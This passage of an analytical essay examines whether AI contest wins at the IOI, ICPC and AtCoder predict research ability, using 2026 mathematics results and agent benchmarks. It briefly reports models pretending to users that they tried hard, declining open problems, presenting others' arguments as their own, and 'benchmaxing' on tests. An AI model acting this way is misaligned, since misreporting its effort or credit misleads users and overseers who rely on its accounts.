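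3. It is better to reveal just one safe position first. Aisha then sends the map of the others through that position, while the remaining 15 safe positions already carry the message. This takes 71 packets and earns 79.64 points.
4. For full marks, each safe position carries the distance to the next safe one, and the last leads back to the first. Basma looks for a ring of 16 positions. Cleopatra's 15 are too few to make one, and a safe position always leads to another safe position, so the only ring of 16 is the true one.

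Aisha can write each distance in step 4 using as many bits as the distance itself. The distances add up to 31, so they take 31 bits in total. The safe positions in 66 packets carry 66 × 16 = 1,056 bits. Subtracting 31 leaves 1,025, exactly enough for the longest message and a marker for where it begins.

With the relaxed submission limit, OpenAI's o1-ioi reached step 3. Its program, printed in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, has a neater opening than the official solution because it reveals the first safe position in four packets instead of five. Over those four packets, the 16 safe positions carry all 16 possible four-bit patterns, one each, so every position Cleopatra controls must repeat a safe position's pattern. She controls only 15 positions, so at least one pattern appears only once, and Basma knows that its position is safe.

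The argument is clever, which helps explain Chen's surprise. He had thought the models were good at recognising problems that resemble earlier ones, and *Message* seemed too ad hoc for that. He concluded that AI has "a different intuition for what's easy", and that people and AI could therefore do remarkable research together.

One remembered problem is weak evidence, though. Chen gave no scores for the students, and we would need those to compare how hard the problem was for humans and models. *Message* may also be less ad hoc for a model trained on a wide range of text, because the first step is a standard method from coding theory, the study of sending data reliably through unreliable channels, and a school student may never have met it. The last 20 points needed a completely different idea, according to the official account, and o1-ioi didn't find it.

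### Objections from competitive programmers

The Codeforces users who discussed the ICPC results wanted to know how many solutions the models had generated and what the run had cost. The number of attempts can change what a perfect score means. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent try. Over 500 tries, the chance of at least one correct program is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. The system still has to identify the correct program, but in a programming contest it can rule out many wrong ones by running them on test inputs. OpenAI's low number of submissions shows that it selected well, but not how much computing it used beforehand.

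OpenAI's system may have worked on all twelve problems at once, as one Codeforces user inferred from how close together its accepted answers came. Students can't work this way. Arizona State University, writing about its own team at the finals, describes three students sharing one computer. In its paper on the 2024 olympiad, OpenAI had already acknowledged that parallel thinking is an "innate advantage over humans". Terence Tao's objection about test conditions applies here too.

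Another user noticed that the two companies had entered under different arrangements. Google's system competed live in a remote environment and started ten minutes after the students. OpenAI used a special test environment for AI, which the user suspected gave it more resources, quoting a statement that it "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment". OpenAI's researchers said that the system had the same PDF and five hours as the students, sent its programs to the official judge and had no custom program managing the models during the contest. They also posted the solutions, but gave no figure for computing power. The ICPC's confirmation doesn't cover computing power either, at least for Google, since Lin and Cheng state that it applied to the submitted solutions and not the system that produced them.

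Another objection is that competitive programming is "trivial to verify", as a commenter in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* put it. The ICPC result is therefore weaker evidence than the IMO proofs of progress on work that no program can check. It also gives little evidence about whether a model can decide what to build, or work on a large program that other people wrote.

OpenAI's researchers largely accepted this. Pachocki limited his claim to "well-specified questions" and about five hours, and named open-ended problems and longer projects as the next challenge. El-Kishky said that contests were a way to measure progress and not the goal. In a16z's joint interview with the two men, *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025), either Chen or Pachocki called real-world coding "very messy" (the transcript labels both as Chen). The same speaker said the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding product,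 also had to work on style, on how much initiative the model takes and on how long a programmer is willing to wait, none of which a contest judge tests.

Other developers still train models specifically for the contests. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) presents a complete training process specialised for competitive programming, with the IOI and ICPC as its hardest tests. An outsider therefore can't tell from a gold-level score alone how general the method was.

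### The 2026 AtCoder finals

In 2026 OpenAI's system won both AtCoder divisions. The organisers chose a problem for the heuristic division that they hoped would favour people. After the two-day contest, Psyho wrote that OpenAI had "completely demolished human competitors". He guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that this was hard to estimate.

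The algorithm division followed the next day, with twelve human finalists and five problems. OpenAI's system solved all five and scored 8,300 points. The best human finalist scored 4,300, and no human solved problems C or E. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), the contest was an exhibition match at an event OpenAI sponsored. The organisers had offered 600,000 yen to anyone who finished first and beat the AI.

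After two hours, the system had made several failed attempts at problems D and E, which Psyho considered unusually hard even for AtCoder. It solved D after about three hours and E later. Psyho thought this marked a change, because earlier systems had either solved a problem quickly or not at all.

Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the livestream that he had expected the system to solve everything, but that D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. On earlier contests it had usually finished in under an hour. He described it as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release, with a small program around it to increase test-time compute. The winning system was therefore much closer to a public product than the unreleased models of 2025 were, although its extra compute may still set it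 apart. Minaiev said OpenAI couldn't have solved most of the problems six months earlier.

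## From contests to research: Chen's argument and the evidence to December 2026

Chen doesn't treat winning contests as an end in itself. In a public conversation with Terence Tao in March 2026, recorded in IPAM's *Terence Tao and Mark Chen* (2026), he said that OpenAI took no pride in solving IMO problems and that the goal had always been to advance science. His case for counting contest results as progress towards that goal goes roughly like this:

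1. Contest problems demand new ideas, because the setters try to defeat known techniques.
2. Many of the world's best researchers did very well in these contests.
3. Contest results are therefore "real world markers for success in future research", for models as well as for people.
4. Models that are good at mathematics and code can speed up AI research itself. That produces stronger models, which do better research in turn.

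Either Chen or Pachocki used the phrase about markers in their September 2025 interview with the investment firm a16z. The last step is certainly Chen's view, because he told Tao that OpenAI's core purpose in developing AI was to build stronger AI with it.

In the a16z interview, both men said the next job was to extend how long the models could reason productively, which was then one to five hours. Chen was still using that measure in 2026, when he told Tao that OpenAI judged progress by how long a model could work on its own, and that for research it was "not there yet".

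### From people to models

The argument is weakest where it moves from people to models. Even for people it is loose, since the fact that many top researchers once won medals doesn't tell us how many medallists become good researchers. But even if the link is strong for people, it may not hold for models. A student who wins gold has usually practised for a few years alongside a lot of other schooling, and still has the curiosity and stamina behind the medal when starting research. A company can train a model directly on thousands of similar problems, which may raise its score without developing the other qualities that help the student do research.

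Chen and Tao described a case of this. One of the two men in the a16z interview had named persistence as a key trait in a researcher. Yet Chen told Tao that when a problem is too hard, a model will often run a couple of quick tests, give up and pretend to the user that it tried hard. Stopping this takes a lot of reinforcement learning, done in the right way. Tao had seen models look up one of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, find that it was open and decline to try, so he forbade them to use the internet and told them the problem was easy. By then OpenAI had had models that performed at gold-medal level for more than six months, though few human gold medallists would need to be handled this way.

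In the a16z interview, the speaker explained that before reasoning models, OpenAI trained a model on a great deal of text and used tests to see how well it had generalised. With reinforcement learning, the speaker conceded, it can train a model to be an expert in a chosen domain, which can produce an extremely good score that "doesn't indicate as great generalization to other things". The same speaker then called the mathematics and programming contests the most exciting sign of progress that year. Those two statements are compatible only if OpenAI's contest models weren't trained as narrow experts, so the dispute over its methods matters a great deal to Chen's argument.

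In Latent Space's June 2026 interview, *OpenAI’s Research Playbook*, Chen said people at OpenAI use the word "benchmaxing" for finding tasks very similar to those in a benchmark and overtraining on them, so that the score no longer reflects how well the model generalises. He thought the field was in an "evals crisis", because models had already mastered most of the tests that everyone trusts. He proposed continuing to write new tests, bringing in outside organisations, and separating the people who write tests from the people who train models. He also said reinforcement learning has the least direct use in fields such as creative writing, where two experts can disagree completely. Experts can more easily agree on contest answers, which is a reason to expect models to be better at contests than in fields like these.

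### The 42 puzzle

Chen described a test of his own to Core Memory in December 2025. You have a random number generator for each prime below 42. The generator for 2 returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, the one for 3 returns 0, 1 or 2, and so on up to 41. The task is to produce a uniformly random number from 0 to 41 with the fewest calls on average.

Since 42 = 2 × 3 × 7, one call to each of the generators for 2, 3 and 7 is enough. A standard trick needs fewer calls on average. It calls the generator for 41 twice, which gives 41 × 41 = 1,681 equally likely pairs. It assigns 40 pairs to each of the 42 numbers, which uses up 1,680, and starts again if the remaining pair comes up. The average is 2 × 1,681/1,680, or about 2.0012 calls.

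The best possible answer is exactly 2:

1. No method can ever stop after one call. Any single result has a probability of at least 1/41, and each number is allowed only 1/42.
2. Two calls are always enough. First call the generator for 41. After 21 of its results, call the generator for 2; after another 14, the generator for 3; and after the last 6, the generator for 7.
3. Each of these groups has 42 equally likely endings, because 21 × 2, 14 × 3 and 6 × 7 all equal 42. Give every number from 0 to 41 one ending from each group.
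4. Each number then has probability 1/41 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7) = 1/41 × 41/42 = 1/42.

Chen said that the models got "pretty close to the optimal solution" but that he hadn't seen one find it. He didn't describe their answers, but the method with 1,681 pairs shows how close a routine technique can get. Removing the last 0.0012 takes a new idea, which is to choose the next generator based on the first result. The proof is only a few lines long, and OpenAI's system had solved all twelve ICPC problems three months earlier. So a perfect contest score didn't guarantee the ability to invent a short solution outside the contest. This is only one puzzle, and Chen also worried that describing it in public would get it into training data, so a model that solves it now proves much less.

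### Chen and Tao in March 2026

Chen and Tao spoke at the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics (IPAM) in Los Angeles on 4 March 2026, with James Donovan of OpenAI moderating. A year earlier Tao had compared OpenAI's model to a very ineffective graduate student, and Chen said he didn't blame him. Tao now used AI routinely to search the literature, write code and prove small lemmas he didn't want to bother proving by hand. He had not yet found it useful at the deepest level of solving a problem, where he would want to talk to it as he would a colleague.

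They both called AI's abilities jagged, meaning that it does very well at some tasks and poorly at others that look no harder, and both expected the best work to come from people and AI together. They liked mathematics as a testing ground because a failed proof has minor consequences, unlike a fallen bridge or a botched training run. Chen said OpenAI had run out of good tests written by people, so "doing science is the eval now". Like OpenAI's IMO team, he preferred reasoning in ordinary language because it applies more widely, including in biology.

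Chen and Tao disagreed mostly about what limits progress. Chen thought it was the length of task a model can handle alone, while Tao thought it was checking. Tao said the amount of AI you can use before the output turns into slop is roughly proportional to how strict your verification is. He had seen this in First Proof, a set of ten research problems from working mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that an internal model attempted all ten, and notes that such proofs, unlike contest answers, are hard to judge without expert review. Tao said that some of the proofs people had generated with AI tools were terrible and some quite good, and that there was no effective way to assess how new or interesting each one was. Computers can't yet judge a new definition or a promising conjecture at all.

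Tao also doubted that a solution was always what mathematicians wanted. He compared research to hiking to a waterfall, where walkers see wildlife and meet other hikers on the way. An AI helicopter that dropped them at the waterfall, he said, would give them only the photograph. Chen partly agreed, saying that mathematics was also the partial progress people gather along the way, and suggested that an AI system could store this progress in a kind of global library. Tao replied that it might sometimes help to switch the library off, because he had used powerful techniques on problems with much simpler solutions.

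The full version, OpenAI's *Terence Tao and Mark Chen on AI and Mathematical Discovery* (2026), mislabels many speakers, but the context makes clear who made the forecasts near the end. Tao hoped mathematicians would publish large sets of problems, graded by difficulty, for people and AI to attack together. Chen expected that within a year people could trust a model with tasks that take a person several days. He also hoped for really big breakthroughs, calling what the models were then proving "good and all". Earlier he had given solving the Navier–Stokes problem as an example of a result that nobody could dispute.

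### Open problems solved in 2026

The first big result came in May, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős. He had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. Shein (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, reports that the company described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model and that outside mathematicians reviewed the proof. Quanta Magazine called it the first historically significant proof from an AI model. The proof applied ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had used successfully on the problem, so it supplied the new idea that Chen's first step requires. People built on the proof, improving the result within weeks, and related techniques soon settled other questions.

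In June, before the larger results, Chen told Latent Space that it was "no longer a surprise" when models found new theorems. He said there were now moves like AlphaGo's move 37 in almost every field.

On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of its next model, Astra, found the arguments, people wrote them up with the model's help, and the model turned each one into a Lean proof. The results included a tighter limit on how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions, and a proof that non-sofic groups exist. A sofic group is one that finite structures can approximate, and mathematicians had long wondered whether every group was sofic. OpenAI put the cost of the tokens at about $2,000. Willison (2026) read that as the cost of each problem and pointed out that the company hadn't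 said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

Mathematicians then objected to how OpenAI had presented the work. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said the sphere-packing proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper of his, which the model had presented as its own. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge traced the key step about groups to ideas in two papers from 2016 and 2019. OpenAI changed its claim that the problems had seen no progress for a decade. Five months earlier, an audience member had worried that AI companies would get the credit for other people's work, and Chen had said the credit should go to the mathematicians.

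The missing citations affect how inventive the results can be considered, though not whether the theorems are true. Scientific American attributed the success to superhuman patience in fitting existing pieces together, not to a profound leap. That fairly describes the result on groups, though a lot of good human mathematics also combines two known ideas that nobody had put together. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the argument creative as well as elementary.

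On 8 September OpenAI announced the result Chen had used as his example. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the question was whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest under a smooth force. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches, and its speed grows without limit in a finite time while its energy stays finite. About 10,000 agents, all copies of an internal model, found the proof within 88 hours of the project's start. A Lean version took another 17 hours.

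In the a16z interview, Chen or Pachocki had used a problem of this kind to argue that the line between well-defined and open-ended work disappears when problems take a long time to solve. The statement to be proved is exact, but the solver has to decide which fields might be relevant and plan a programme of work. People at OpenAI made some of those decisions, telling separate groups of agents to look for a proof or a disproof. When about 100 agents solved a related problem without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex to pass the most useful findings between groups. The agents found the mathematics, but Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes them as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

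The October release is better evidence of that. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports 372 results that solve open problems or make substantial progress on them, almost all from one agent and one prompt. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. This time the company gave the number of attempts, which The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) puts at about 4,000. The success rate was therefore around 9%, close to the rate in Tao's example from March, in which mathematicians post a hundred problems and an AI solves perhaps ten.

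For mathematics, then, Chen's forecast was right. Major research results followed the gold-level contest results of 2025 within a year, and most of the October results needed neither thousands of parallel attempts nor a special procedure. The contest results predicted the research results, which is all a marker has to do, but this doesn't show that contest skill caused the research skill. The 2026 models were new, and more computing and better training could have improved both.

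### The Fields medallists' objection

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a joint declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). Tao was one of the signatories. They accepted that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields, but objected to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks, because solving problems is only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians want.

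This objection repeats Tao's point about the waterfall. It questions the target without disputing Chen's forecast. A contest score is a proxy for the ability to solve research problems, and a solved problem is a proxy for understanding, so a company can do well on both and still miss what mathematicians value. The unit-distance proof did lead to further work by people, but it is much less clear whether mathematicians can absorb 372 results at once.

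More than 7,000 people had signed within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Proofs and Prompts also published a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argued that ideas of what counts as understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb, and people may have to interpret AI proofs together in the same way. That hope is reasonable, but it depends on somebody doing the interpreting, and OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences for that purpose.

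### AI research and paid work

Chen's argument also covers work outside mathematics. His example at IPAM was a project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, in which AI had helped make protein synthesis about 40% cheaper. AI research is the most direct test of his argument, because he expects models that are good at mathematics and code to speed it up.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, which contestants never have to do because the organisers choose the problems.

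OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. The company estimated that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models. OpenAI's contest record is strongest in programming, so this failure rate is a problem for the simple version of Chen's argument, though it fits the objection that contests don't test work on large programs.

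The figures also bear on Chen's one-year forecast from March, which runs until March 2027. He spoke of tasks that one could trust a model to do, and agents that fail more than half the time at jobs of two to four hours don't yet meet that standard. But doubling the success rate in seven months is fast progress, and agents can already do some tasks of several days.

Results on ordinary paid work are lower still. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported 41.3% for that model and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored this low even though an internal version of it had found the ten mathematical results in August, settling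 long-open conjectures.

Latent Space asked Chen why models that excel at olympiads struggle with mundane tasks. He said the models lack much of the context a person has, and that people naturally learn a lesson from one task and apply it to the next. He also recounted a researcher's remark to Pachocki about now having "an army of really dumb" gold medallists, to which Pachocki replied that this was already his situation in real life.
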